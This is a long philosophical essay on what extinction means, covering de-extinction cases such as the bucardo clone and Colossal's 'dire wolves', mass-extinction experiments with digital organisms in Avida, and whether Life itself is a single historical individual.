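Keeping Delord's senses of extinction separate is simpler. The po'ouli would then have been demographically extinct for more than fifty years but never informationally extinct. Delord allows that species can go extinct and be recreated. On this approach, stored genomes make informational extinction rarer but not demographic extinction.

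### Sightings and relationships

Finkelman prefers one concept of extinction to three. He proposes that a species is extinct if and only if the probability of any observer encountering it approaches zero. The idea comes from the statistical methods biologists use to estimate when a species died out, which extrapolate from the dates of past sightings. On his account, Delord's three senses mark stages in the decline of this probability. A functionally extinct species is hard to find, a demographically extinct one is harder, and once the information is lost, nothing remains to be found or revived.

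This fits how biologists decide that a species is extinct. According to a glossary from UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, the Red List of threatened species lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that every individual has died. But that rule sets the evidence needed for a listing, whereas Finkelman makes the chance of an encounter part of what extinction is. If the observers must be real, every species on Earth would become extinct on the day the last observer died, even those with living members. If imaginary observers are enough, the chance of an encounter depends on how many members exist and where they are, so deciding whether a species is extinct again requires counting its members. Finkelman's account does explain why better technology can change a species' status, which he considers an advantage, but it also implies that a research grant could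 make the po'ouli less extinct without any change to the vials in the freezer.

In *Extinct and Alive* (2022), Christopher Preston suggests that genetic technologies may alter a group of organisms so much that we could appropriately call the change an extinction, even though the group still has living members. He has also written about the whitebark pine, a North American mountain tree. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, quotes him as saying that the concern in such cases is "not a loss of life, but a loss of arrangement". Plenty of trees may remain after people have disrupted their relationships with the organisms around them.

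Preston has identified a real loss, but calling it extinction has drawbacks. Conservationists need a word for the point when no trees are left to protect, and "functionally extinct" already covers a species that has lost its place in an ecosystem. His point about altered organisms is harder to dismiss. If editing changed every living member of a species beyond recognition, the result would be much like phyletic extinction, though it could take one generation instead of thousands.

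### How much a record has to contain

Whether a species is informationally extinct depends on what counts as "the information needed to produce new members". A genome sequence is the obvious candidate, and researchers have reconstructed full genomes for the woolly mammoth, the aurochs and the passenger pigeon. But a sequence cannot produce an animal by itself. Researchers would edit the DNA of a living relative's cells to match the sequence, and they would still have to turn an edited cell into an animal.

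Reviving an extinct mammal means cloning it. Odenbaugh describes how researchers place the nucleus of a body cell in an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. Other animals must supply the egg and the womb. In 2003 researchers used this method to clone a bucardo, an extinct subspecies of ibex, but the clone had a deformed lung and died soon after birth. Such a clone also lacks some of the original's DNA. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry some DNA of their own, and a clone gets most of its mitochondria from the egg.

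Birds are even harder to clone. An egg cell moves down the hen's oviduct with its yolk, gathering albumen, membranes and finally a shell, and nobody can yet replace the nucleus without disrupting this process. Researchers plan instead to take the cells that develop into sperm and eggs from the lost species and put them into the embryo of a related one. The bird that hatches would have cells from both species, and breeding these birds together could produce chicks of the lost species. Any attempt to revive the po'ouli would probably have to use this longer method.

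Cells from one animal are also a poor sample of a species. The bucardo's cells came from the last survivor, a female, so they contain no Y chromosome and could not produce a male. An article from the Nelson Institute reports that a geneticist named Pelegrí was surprised to hear that researchers hoped to bring back a whole species from one animal's cells. He considers even a population of 100 close to extinction.

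Some traits typical of a species are not stored in its genome. Songbirds, for example, commonly learn their songs from adults, and a po'ouli raised by people would have no adult po'ouli to learn from. If a bird without the song would still be a po'ouli, as most people would say, then the song is not part of "the information needed" to bring the species back, although the species would be poorer without it.

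Without an egg, there is no bird. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine needed both a description and something that could build from it. In a species, the genome is the description, and an egg cell in a suitable body does the building. A species could therefore become informationally extinct even if its record is unchanged. Suppose a museum has a perfect copy of the mammoth's genome and the last elephant dies. No remaining animal could turn that file into a mammoth. A very advanced laboratory might still build the egg from chemicals, so we have to say whether we mean information that someone could use now or information that someone could use in principle. The first reading is more useful to a conservationist, while the second makes informational extinction very rare.

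### Pausing, saving and deleting programs

These concepts are harder to apply to digital organisms, because people can stop, copy and restore them exactly. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes an organism in Avida as a genome, which is a sequence of instructions, and a virtual processor that carries them out. A population of these organisms can grow, evolve and disappear, so we can discuss its extinction without first deciding whether its members are literally alive.

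If an experimenter pauses a population of programs, none of them executes anything until she resumes the run, and then each continues from the step it had reached. The campion tissue aged in the permafrost, but a paused program does not age as long as the computer's memory stays intact. Saving the population to disk and switching off the computer has the same effect, provided that the file records the state of every virtual processor as well as the genomes.

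If a living program would be an electronic activity, a population of programs has no living members while it is paused, because the activity has stopped. If suspended animation is a way of staying alive, as Boden says of frozen spores, the paused population may have thousands. Either way, it is hard to treat pausing and saving differently, since they differ only in whether the data are in a memory chip or on a disk.

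A backup is the same sort of file, but the experimenter makes it while the population continues to run. It would be strange to call this file a second, sleeping population. Deleting the running population does not change the file, so it would be equally strange to say that the deletion turns it into a sleeping population. It is more natural to say that the population has died and a record of it survives. But the file could be identical, bit for bit, to one that she made by saving the population and switching it off. The demographic definition of extinction therefore does not clearly settle whether a saved population is extinct. Biologists never had to settle this, because nobody could copy an entire organism while it went on living.

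| What happens to the population | Demographically extinct? | Informationally extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused, or saved and switched off | Disputed | No |
| Deleted, with a backup | Yes | No |
| Deleted everywhere | Yes | Yes, unless someone can recompute it |
| Deleted everywhere, then the same code arises by chance | Depends on whether descent matters | It was, but the information exists again |

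For most of the history of life, demographic and informational extinction happened at nearly the same time. Only living organisms copied genomes, so when the last one died, its DNA began to decay and there was no way to use what remained. Copying the information outside organisms breaks this connection, because the copies can be kept in many places and don't depend on the population's survival. Exact restoration weakens it further. The cloned bucardo developed in another animal's egg and womb, whereas a program restored from a complete save file is identical to the original, bit for bit. A population of such programs could go demographically extinct and be restored repeatedly, as long as it had a backup.

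The information can also disappear first, while members are still running. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* describes Avida populations of various sizes that evolved for 250,000 generations. Of 100 populations with ten programs each, 47 died out, compared with one in 100 with twenty programs and none with thirty or more. The small populations had evolved large genomes that accumulated harmful mutations until the programs could produce only nonviable offspring. If nobody had kept an earlier copy, these populations were informationally extinct shortly before their last member stopped.

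Digital parasites need more than their own code, just as a bucardo needs more than its genome. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* describes pathogens in Avida that cannot draw energy from their environment and instead take processing time from a host. A pathogen can infect a host only if it can perform at least one of the logical tasks that the host performs. A backup of the pathogen alone would therefore be useless without suitable hosts. However, the hosts, the virtual processors and the rest of the software are also information, so someone could save them too and would then need only an ordinary computer to run them. A bird cannot be backed up this way, because nobody can store a working egg as a file.

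Deleting every copy of a program may not destroy the information needed to recreate it. An Avida run generates its pseudorandom events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same events. Yedid (2007), in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, used this to repeat the same 100,000-update history several times and then subject it to different disasters. Someone who lost every save file but kept the seed, the first ancestor, the settings and the software could therefore regenerate the whole population, with every mutation in the same place.

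Chance could also bring a program back, but the odds depend on its length. A particular string of 64 bytes, the size of the programs in the 2024 soup experiment, has about one chance in 10^154 of appearing in a random draw. A self-copier of some kind is far more likely to appear. The one-byte self-copier in Forth should turn up about once in every 256 random bytes, so deleting it would not make it informationally extinct for long. Delord's "final" extinction is therefore permanent only for things too complicated to arise again by chance.

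### Mass extinctions in Avida

In experiments at Michigan State University under Richard Lenski and Charles Ofria, Gabriel Yedid compared two kinds of disaster, one that killed nearly every program and one that cut off most of the programs' food. The comparison shows how far the loss of members can differ from the loss of information.

Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 programs and began with a single handwritten ancestor of 50 instructions. Programs earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logical tasks, each tied to a resource that ran down with use. The computer supplied resources only for the two simplest tasks, NOT and NAND. The others depended on by-products, which formed a food chain with the hardest task, EQU, at the top. A program that used three units of the resource for one task released one unit for each task above it. EQU consisted of comparing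 two strings of bits to find where they matched. The resources were only simulated, as Yedid acknowledges, but the programs really did copy themselves, mutate and compete.

He let 100 populations evolve for 100,000 updates. In one update, each program executes about 30 instructions. In the "pulse" extinction, he killed all but four randomly chosen programs in each population. In the "press" extinction, he cut the supply of resources to a hundredth of its normal level for 5,000 updates, without killing any programs directly. The populations then had another 100,000 updates to recover. The table gives the average number of updates before activity returned to its earlier level.

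| Level of the food chain | After the random cull | After starvation |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 7,650 | 28,450 |
| AND, ORN, OR | 6,900 | 32,200 |
| ANDN, NOR, XOR | 19,950 | 85,150 |
| EQU | 37,050 | More than 100,000 |

Recovery was much slower after starvation, even though the grids were still nearly full when it ended. While food was scarce, code for finding and using it was a burden, and short programs that did little except copy themselves took over. The average number of instructions needed to reproduce fell from 1,356 to 282. Crowding could also have delayed the recovery, so Yedid moved survivors of both disasters from 50 populations into empty grids. The survivors of starvation still recovered more slowly, which means much of the damage was in their genomes.

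The cull killed 99.9% of the programs and removed EQU from 27 populations. Starvation left the grids nearly full but removed EQU from 79 of the 87 populations that had evolved it. Starvation therefore destroyed more of this information, although a count of living members would rank the cull as the worse disaster.

Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, examined the family trees to see whether many lines had survived starvation by decaying into simple copiers, a digital version of phyletic extinction. Some had, but many others died out completely. At the end of the famine, 52% of the starved populations still had the same most recent common ancestor as before, and eight had lost every branching that came before the famine. Among undisturbed populations, 11% lost their original common ancestor over the whole experiment.

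It is less clear how many species died, because programs that reproduce without sex do not fall into species by themselves. To count species, Yedid switched off mutation and let the programs compete until only types that could coexist were left. By this measure, the populations had about six species before starvation, three at the end of it, and about six again after recovery. Some of the later species were what Yedid called "doppelgangers", which performed the same tasks as an earlier species but were more closely related to a different one. If a species is defined by its role in an ecosystem, the earlier species had returned, but if it is defined by its lineage, the earlier species was extinct and another had taken its place.

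EQU itself came back in much the same way. Yedid analysed 52 populations that lost the ability and evolved it again, some within a few dozen updates and others after tens of thousands. In 31 of them, it reappeared in a line that had never had it. Even when the same line recovered the ability, the code could be new. In one such line, an ancestor had used 15 instructions for EQU, and eight were still in place after the famine, but the new version used none of those eight. A task can therefore return after the information for doing it has gone, because a different solution can evolve.

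Another 26 populations never regained EQU in the time available. In half of these, the program that first evolved EQU still had living descendants after the famine. Yedid took the most common descendant from each of these 13 populations and started 20 new runs with it. EQU evolved in 180 of the 260 runs, about as often as in runs started with descendants from populations that had regained it. These lines had not lost the capacity to evolve EQU, and the original populations had mostly been unlucky. Nobody could have discovered this from the fossils of a real extinction, because the test required reviving stored organisms and letting them evolve again many times.

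### The verdict on the archive

In the archive case, where only a genome and frozen cells remain, the species is functionally extinct because it plays no part in any ecosystem. The relationships that Preston cares about are also gone. The species did not undergo phyletic extinction, because its lineage ended instead of evolving into another species.

A species with no living animals, only frozen cells, is demographically extinct unless a frozen cell counts as a member of the species. Novak's concept of a "torpid species" would allow this, but the cells are better understood as parts of dead animals that could help produce new ones if someone supplied an egg and a body to grow in. The species is not informationally extinct as long as both are available. If its last close relatives died, it could become informationally extinct even while the cells stayed frozen, at least for anyone who could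 not build a substitute for the egg. On Finkelman's account, its status would depend on how likely a revival was, and so on what laboratories could do.

The po'ouli is in a worse position than this idealised case. As far as anyone can tell, the species has no living members. Because the cells in the vials lack the W chromosome, a laboratory might one day use them to produce males, but not the females that a breeding population would need.

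## Whether a species can continue in a new material

If a laboratory worked around the missing chromosome and hatched a chick from the po'ouli's frozen cells, the chick might be a po'ouli or a new kind of bird that closely resembled one. Genetic tests would not settle this, because people could agree about every gene in the chick and still disagree about what makes a bird a po'ouli. The same disagreement arises over whether a species could continue as software or in another material, but it is easier to see in animals that people have made or might soon make.

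### Descent or similarity

In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), Ghiselin argued that because species are historical individuals, their names are proper names, like "Rome", and they have no defining properties. He compared species to firms. A firm can replace all its staff and still be the same firm, and a stranger does not become an employee by behaving exactly like one.

Evolution makes it hard for any trait to define a species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a trait would have to occur in every member for as long as the species lasted, and in no other organism in the history of life. Mutation can remove a trait from any member, and different species can evolve the same trait separately, as pandas and primates did with opposable thumbs.

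Boyd's property clusters require less, since no single trait has to be universal. But a caterpillar looks more like other caterpillars than like the butterfly it will become, and the males and females of one species can differ greatly. Biologists group these different forms into one species because of their common descent. The encyclopedia presents this as an objection to Boyd's view. Other philosophers, including Samir Okasha, still treat species as kinds but define each kind by a relation, such as descent from a particular ancestor. Their view leads to much the same conclusions as Hull's. For an extinct species, then, whether membership depends on descent or similarity matters more than whether species are kinds or individuals.

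### The argument that extinction is final

If similarity is enough, an extinct species returns as soon as somebody makes a sufficiently similar animal. Hull thought no extinct species could ever return. In a 1983 passage quoted in Slater and Clatterbuck's *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, he added that this was a comment on how evolutionary biologists think of species and not a prediction about technology. Odenbaugh sets out an argument that starts from Hull's claim that species are connected historical entities. An extinct species could return only if it included new organisms with no causal connection to the old ones. But a historical entity cannot have disconnected parts, so an extinct species cannot return.

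Odenbaugh argues that the new organisms would be causally connected to the old ones. Nobody doubts that a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation is human, and a laboratory that makes an animal from the cells of an extinct species is likewise helping organisms to reproduce.

The last living bucardo, Celia, died after a storm brought a tree bough down on her in January 2000, according to Campbell and Whittle in *Resurrecting Extinct Species*. Researchers had already frozen tissue from her ear, and they later put nuclei from her cells into goat eggs. Qureshi reports in *Reversing extinction* that 208 embryos led to seven pregnancies and a single birth, and that the kid died within minutes. No bucardo was alive between Celia's death and the kid's birth in 2003, but Celia's cells existed throughout, and the kid's nuclear DNA came from them. If the team had cloned Celia during her lifetime,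 few people would have denied that the clone was a bucardo. It is hard to see why Celia's death should have changed the clone's species.

Ghiselin thought extinction was final for a separate reason. A dead organism never comes back, and if a species is an individual too, it should be equally unable to return. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that some individuals seem to exist with interruptions, such as a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together. They also doubt that species are much like organisms, whose parts work together far more closely. Delord had argued that a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler. Slater and Clatterbuck agree, but point out that the clone would still be human, and that bringing back a species requires only new members, not the same animals.

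They also find a logical gap in Hull's argument, using an example from the philosopher Judith Crane. A car can run on petrol, but it does not follow that every car has petrol in it. Similarly, a species may need connected generations to evolve without needing them at every moment to exist. Alastair Gunn imagined a species that survived each winter only as unfertilised eggs and sperm, and thought nobody would say that a new species evolved every spring. These replies show that a lineage can survive a period without living members, but they leave open what has to survive in the meantime.

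Another objection is that a mammoth grown from an elephant's egg would be a hybrid. Odenbaugh replies that the brown bears on three Alaskan islands are still brown bears, even though they have polar bear mitochondria and less than 1% of their nuclear DNA comes from polar bears. This is a good defence of cloned mammoths, but not of elephants with a few mammoth genes. Most of such an animal's DNA is elephant DNA, so by the same reasoning it is an elephant.

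### Three ways to make a mammoth

In 2018 Finkelman examined whether an extinct species could be resurrected under 21 definitions of "species", and his verdicts were mixed. He imagined three woolly mammoths, each as similar to the originals as possible. Scientists clone the first from a preserved cell nucleus and an Asian elephant's egg, make the second by editing elephant DNA until it matches a mammoth's, and produce the third by selectively breeding elephants for mammoth traits.

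| Imagined animal | Is a mammoth | Depends on a further assumption | Is not a mammoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gene-edited elephant | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Back-bred elephant | 2 | 2 | 17 |

Ten of the definitions treat species as individuals. All ten exclude the edited and back-bred animals because these descend from elephants, whatever they look like. The ten differ on the clone. One defines a species by genetic similarity among organisms that descend from the same speciation event, and it includes her because she inherited her nuclear DNA from mammoths. The internodal concept defines a species by its place between two branchings of the evolutionary tree, and it excludes her because her parentage is on the elephant branch. Under others, the answer depends on whether a lineage can continue across a gap in time.

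Definitions based on overall similarity count all three animals as mammoths, but only because Finkelman stipulated that they would be nearly identical to mammoths. A concept based on whether animals from different periods could have interbred includes the clone and the edited elephant. It excludes the back-bred animal because she could probably also breed with her recent elephant ancestors, and they would then have to count as mammoths too.

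Another five definitions exclude all three animals because they apply only to organisms that exist at the same time. On Finkelman's reading, these include Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, in which members of a species interbreed, since no clone can breed with a mammoth that died thousands of years ago. These five verdicts deserve little weight, because an elephant alive today cannot breed with one that died in 1700 either, and Mayr thought it irrelevant to ask whether organisms from different times belong to one species. Without these five, only four definitions clearly exclude the clone. Faunalytics' *Jurassic Park And The Meaning Of Life*, a summary for animal advocates, concludes from Finkelman's test that cloning could not fully revive a species, which is a stronger claim than his verdicts support. The counts also can't be treated as independent votes, since some of these definitions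 are closely related.

Finkelman and the philosopher Helena Siipi had earlier distinguished four ways of describing a successful attempt. They apply to Celia's clone as follows.

| Description | Was the clone a bucardo? | What happened to the bucardo? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, she was a copy of one | It has been extinct since 2000 |
| Re-creation | Yes | It has been extinct since 2000, even while the clone was alive |
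| Non-extinction | Yes | It did not go extinct in 2000 |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | It went extinct in 2000, came back for a few minutes, and went extinct again |

Siipi and Finkelman found that re-creation was incompatible with every species concept they considered, which is unsurprising, since it requires an extinct species to have a living member. Replication fits some interbreeding and ecological concepts and keeps extinction final. Non-extinction, which is how Odenbaugh would describe any real revival, also keeps extinction final. Literal resurrection does not, and Siipi and Finkelman thought it fitted only concepts based on similarity.

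If "extinct" has Delord's demographic sense, the bucardo is most naturally described as literally resurrected, because there were no living animals for three years and then there was one. It seems that someone who defines species by descent could also describe it this way, provided that frozen cells can continue a lineage across the gap.

### Colossal's wolves

In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. The Week's *If it looks like a dire wolf is it a dire wolf* (2025) explains that the company edited a small number of gray wolf genes to produce traits like those of a dire wolf, then implanted the embryos in domestic dogs. Three pups survived.

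Colossal's "dire wolves" are gray wolves by descent. National Geographic reports that the company's analysis of fossil DNA traced the dire wolf lineage to interbreeding between two early canids about 4.5 million years ago, and that Colossal itself said dire wolves were not just an ancient version of today's gray wolves.

The company's case therefore depended on similarity. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, said it was using a morphological species concept, which defines a species by appearance, though her later clarification gave Live Science its headline, *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. Colossal has to show that its wolves look right, whereas Finkelman could stipulate that his mammoths did. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Canid Specialist Group, which specialises in wild dogs, assessed the claim within two weeks. Its *Conservation perspectives on gene editing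 in wild canids* (2025) credited the company with a significant advance in isolating cells. But the group found no evidence that the animals were both physically distinct from gray wolves and similar to dire wolves, according to The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*. It added that nobody knows much about a dire wolf's appearance or behaviour, and it declined to call the animals even proxies, or stand-ins, for the extinct species.

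Colossal defends its claim as "functional" de-extinction and argues that the lack of an agreed definition of "species" supports its position. That lack of agreement would help only if the animals met one of the serious definitions, and on the specialists' evidence they do not meet even the one Shapiro chose. Colossal has also described the work more modestly, as a "dire wolf proxy project", in its *IUCN SSC Alignment*.

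Critics have maintained their objections. Phil Seddon, who chaired the IUCN working group on de-extinction, told the Science Media Centre that these were genetically modified wolves and that extinction was still forever. The biologist Lynch, who states his opposition to the company at the start of a 2026 preprint, argues there that its usage distorts the concept of a species. The wolves show very little about whether de-extinction is possible, because a failure to make a dire wolf is compatible with every view about what would count as success.

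### Descent through a computer file

Frozen cells physically connect a clone to her ancestors, but a genome can also survive only as data. Whether data can continue a lineage depends on what reproduction is. *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?* (Piotrowska, 2018) builds on work by the philosopher James Griesemer and proposes three conditions for reproduction. Some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent, or have come from such parts by a chain of the same kind (overlap). Those parts must help the offspring develop its own ability to reproduce (development), and they must be of a sort that would pass to the next generation (persistence). A transplanted kidney meets the overlap condition but not the others, so a kidney donor is not the recipient's parent.

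DNA that chemists build from scratch to match a mammoth's sequence fails the overlap condition, since none of it was ever in a mammoth. Piotrowska concludes that an animal made with it would not continue the lineage, however closely it resembled a mammoth. She thinks DNA copied by the polymerase chain reaction, a method of multiplying DNA in a test tube, does meet the condition at every step, because each new double helix keeps one strand of the previous one, as happens when cells divide. On her account the amount of DNA does not matter, so even a small piece of mammoth DNA could connect an elephant calf to the mammoths, though she treats this connection as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the species.

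Two comparisons support her view. Gunn found it odd to think that a plant species stored only on a floppy disk would go extinct when someone erased the disk. Griesemer compared a synthetic genome to a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which is made by the copyist rather than by the original painting.

Neither comparison is decisive. Erasing the last record of a plant would make it informationally extinct, which sounds odd only if we expect all extinction to involve a death. The comparison with painting overlooks that a species lasts only because organisms keep making new ones, whereas a copy of the *Mona Lisa* is a substitute for the original. *On the Authenticity of De-Extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument* makes a similar point about landscapes, which, unlike organisms, do not exist by reproducing.

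The overlap condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. If a scientist starts with one molecule of mammoth DNA and doubles it 30 times, she has about a billion molecules, but only two contain a strand from the mammoth. The piece that ends up in the elephant will almost certainly contain none of the original material. A series of copies, each made in contact with the last, connects it to the mammoth. Reading the sequence into a computer and building the DNA from it also makes a series of copies, and the order of the letters in the mammoth still determines their order in the calf. Hull needed a chain of generations because selection requires inheritance, and this kind of inheritance can pass through a computer file. Piotrowska acknowledges that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has rejected the overlap condition too.

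Something close to this happened in 2010. A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute used a computer record of the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* to assemble the whole genome from synthetic DNA. They then transferred it into a cell of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. The cell multiplied, and its descendants had the characteristics of *M. mycoides*.

If reproduction requires parent and offspring to share material, these bacteria descend only from *M. capricolum*, which supplied the membrane and all the machinery of the first cell. If it doesn't, they also descend from *M. mycoides*, through a file. The second description explains more, because the bacteria have the traits of *M. mycoides* and will pass them on. But only the genome passed through the computer. The team still needed a living cell, which came from an unbroken line of earlier cells. The experiment therefore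 shows that a file can carry an organism's genes to the next generation, but not that a file can carry the whole organism.

### A mammoth made of software

None of these authors considers an animal that exists only as software, so applying their tests to one goes further than they do. Imagine that scientists scan a herd of living woolly mammoths in enough detail to emulate every animal down to its cells, along with the tundra around them. The emulated mammoths graze, migrate and mate. When two of them have a calf, the program combines copies of their genomes, with occasional mutations, and simulates the calf's growth. The real herd dies out, while the emulated one continues for thousands of generations.

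An *interbreeding* concept of species need not exclude emulated mammoths at once. The program copies data from the parents to the calf, so there is real inheritance within the emulated herd, although Harnad would call the mating a mere description of mating. It is harder to say whether emulated and real mammoths belong to one breeding population. If only actual interbreeding counts, they have been separate since the scan.

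If potential interbreeding counts, whether the two herds are one species depends on what keeps them apart. An ocean between two herds does not make them two species, because they could breed if they met. A computer is a more serious barrier, since a simulated sperm cannot fertilise a real egg. But a laboratory could build the DNA that the sperm's genome specifies, much as the 2010 team did for a bacterium, and put it into a real egg. It could also sequence real sperm and enter the result into the program. If mixed parentage became common and the calves were fertile, an interbreeding concept would give some reason to count both herds as one species. A sceptic could object that technicians also move genes between jellyfish and mice, and nobody calls that interbreeding. The objection is only partly convincing, because each mammoth parent would supply half of a complete genome and the calf would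 be an ordinary mammoth.

Under a *descent* concept, whether the emulated herd belongs to the species depends on the overlap condition. Piotrowska would have to exclude the herd, since no part of it was ever part of a mammoth. Without that condition, the herd has a good claim to belong, because the emulated mammoths have the historical link to earlier mammoths that a genetically identical animal on another planet would lack. A new mutation in a real mammoth would appear in her emulation and could pass to the emulation's calves, so selection could continue to act on it after the change of material.

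Descent alone cannot make the emulated animals mammoths, because every new species descends from an old one. Under some species concepts, including the internodal concept, a species ends when its lineage branches. If the scan counts as reproduction and the real herd survives, the lineage branches at the scan, and the emulated mammoths are a new species. Strictly, so are the surviving real ones. If the real herd dies during the scan, the lineage does not branch, and the old species continues in the computer. Whether an emulated mammoth is a mammoth would then depend on what happened to other animals. This is odd, but the internodal concept has the same consequence for populations that split in the ordinary way.

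*Similarity* concepts gave the most support to Finkelman's three animals, but they may give the least to an emulation. An emulated mammoth has no weight, blood or hair, only states in a computer's memory that correspond to them. If the relevant traits are physical, a mouse is more like a mammoth than the emulation is. The emulation resembles a mammoth only in its organisation, so someone who defines species by similarity must decide whether "has long hair" requires strands of keratin or only something that plays the same role in a simulated winter. If a genome is a sequence, the emulation's genome matches a mammoth's letter for letter, but so does a text file containing that sequence.

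Boyd's theory adds a difficulty, since it also considers what keeps the cluster of traits together. Slater and Clatterbuck note that a strict version of the theory would require the same mechanism before and after a gap, and they doubt whether even a resurrected animal would meet that requirement. Among real mammoths, the mechanisms included interbreeding, shared ways of developing and the pressures of a cold climate, all of which a program imitates in the emulated herd.

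### Being alive and belonging to a species

If life is substrate-neutral and the emulated mammoths are alive, that alone does not make them mammoths. Unrelated things can all be alive, but under a descent concept an organism belongs to a species because of its relation to particular ancestors. The unrelated programs, for example, would not belong to any earlier species on Earth even if they were alive. Similarity concepts do not support the inference either, because the traits typical of mammoths might be physical even if the traits required for life are not.

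Belonging to a species does not make something alive either. A dead thylacine in a museum is still classified as a thylacine. The emulated herd might likewise belong to the mammoth species by descent without being alive. The species would then be demographically extinct even though the emulation was still running. For a species to survive in a new material, something made of that material must be able to live and must have the right relation to the earlier members.

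Someone who defines species by descent can accept a change of material, because on that view no property, including being made of flesh, is essential to a species. Mammoths could change their chemistry gradually, like human descendants who replace a little of their tissue in each generation. As long as every calf grew from parts of its parents, each birth could satisfy all three of Piotrowska's conditions, even if the last generation contained no protein. Some biologists would call the result a new species, as in phyletic extinction, but they might say the same about an equally large change within carbon chemistry. Anyone who accepts the overlap condition should therefore object to the scan, which breaks the physical chain, rather than to the silicon.

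## When life itself has ended

Mammoths died out, but elephants survived, and every species known to have gone extinct has left living relatives, if only distant ones. If every organism on Earth died, no relatives would remain. But if programs or machines were still running, whether life had ended would depend on what the word "life" refers to. It could refer to one particular thing that started on the early Earth and has continued ever since, or to a kind of thing that might start in many places, as fires do.

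### Life as one historical individual

*Life on Earth is an individual* (Hermida, 2016) extends Ghiselin and Hull's argument about species to all life. Hermida argues that life on Earth, if all of it has a common origin, is also a single thing with a location, a continuous history and some cohesion. Every living cell came from an earlier cell, so life has continued without interruption for billions of years, although its matter has changed many times. On a smaller scale, an animal stays alive while it replaces its tissues.

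Carlos Mariscal and the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle made a similar case in 2018. They called the individual Life, with a capital L, and defined it as the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) and all its descendants. LUCA is the most recent ancestor shared by everything now alive. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle says that LUCA lived at least 3.5 billion years ago, probably alongside other organisms whose lineages later died out.

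If Life is an individual, it can end only once. A pause need not count as an end, since Hermida allows that a life arguably continues while its processes are suspended but could restart. But once no organism, spore or frozen cell could be revived, Life would have ended for good. Nothing with a separate origin could continue it, however similar. A bird on another planet would not be a po'ouli even if it had a po'ouli's genes, and likewise a microbe there would not be part of Life even if its genome matched that of a microbe here.

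Hermida disagrees with Mariscal and Doolittle about what follows for life in general. Hermida thinks that Life is both an individual and one example of a natural kind, which nobody can yet define. The Roman Empire was likewise both a particular thing and an empire, so its fall did not end empires. Mariscal and Doolittle deny that there is such a kind. According to Hermida's *Natural Selection of Independently Originated Life Clades*, they think it makes no sense to define life, because anyone who tried would only be comparing other things with Life.

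Hermida, like the philosopher Thomas Reydon, replies that an individual need not be the only one of its kind. She adds that the universe is so large that there are very probably others, and that researchers looking for them need criteria, even tentative ones. Her first point is right, but it does not show that the kind exists. The experts who gave 68 definitions of life may have disagreed because they were describing several kinds, or none. Abbott and Persson, in *The problem of defining life*, propose a compromise in which living things share a family resemblance. Whether a program was alive would then depend on its overall similarity to living things, not on any single test.

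Hermida also separates Life from the Earth's biosphere, which by definition belongs to one planet. "Life has ended" can therefore mean three different things.

| What happens | Earth's present biosphere | Life, the family | Life as a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes sterile, but its microbes survive on Mars | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| The whole family dies, but unrelated organisms live elsewhere | Ends | Ends | Continues |
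| Everything alive anywhere dies, and new organisms later arise on Earth | Ends, and a new one forms | Ends | Ends, then begins again |

It is less clear where Life begins. Hermida counts everything that descends from the same origin, including LUCA's ancestors, whereas Mariscal and Doolittle start with LUCA. The difference would matter if a lineage that branched off before LUCA still lived deep underground and was the only one to survive a catastrophe. Life would then have ended by Mariscal and Doolittle's definition but not by Hermida's.

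Both definitions could also be wrong to assume a single starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence cannot distinguish one origin from several. In *Rethinking the Last Universal Common Ancestor of Life*, Bowman, Goldenfeld and colleagues (2026) propose that life arose in many environments with different chemistries, which competed and exchanged components until one became standard. They compare this to the early internet, where several networking protocols competed until one was so widely used that the rest were useless. On their account, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) was this process of convergence, not an organism. Earlier simulations of how the genetic code evolved give this some support. Simulated lineages that could take components from one another repeatedly settled on a single code that coped well with errors, while those that could only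 inherit from their parents got stuck with different and poorer codes.

If this is right, Life formed more like a city that grew out of several villages than like a family with one founder. It could still be a historical individual, since cities are. But something with a separate origin could then join Life, as a neighbouring town can become part of a city. Hermida allows for a similar case, in which two families of separate origin form a hybrid biosphere on one planet. The newcomer would have to join before the last organism died, because after that there would be no Life to join.

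### Life as a kind with many origins

In *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life*, Kempes and Krakauer (2021) argue that life has already begun several times on Earth. They define life as an autonomous system that uses metabolism to take in information useful for survival, stores it, and carries it forward through time. A bacterium does this with its genome, which records what worked for its ancestors.

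The word "autonomous" keeps the definition from including everything that lasts. Kempes and Krakauer measure autonomy by how much of the information in a system's past reaches its future without depending on the environment. A pyramid is well suited to staying upright, but its design came entirely from outside, so it is not alive. A rolling stone that wears smooth and then rolls more easily is not alive either. The definition does not mention copying, because they regard it as only one way to persist. An organism that could repair itself perfectly and avoid being killed would not need to reproduce.

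Kempes and Krakauer's theory has three levels. The lowest is *materials*, such as DNA, cells or transistors. The middle level is *constraints*, which limit what any material can do. For example, no cell can build more internal structure than the available energy allows. The top level is *optimisation*, which covers principles such as natural selection and error correction. Different materials can be subject to the same constraints, and systems with different constraints can follow the same principles. Kempes and Krakauer place life at the top level, so two systems made of different things are equally alive if they follow the right principles.

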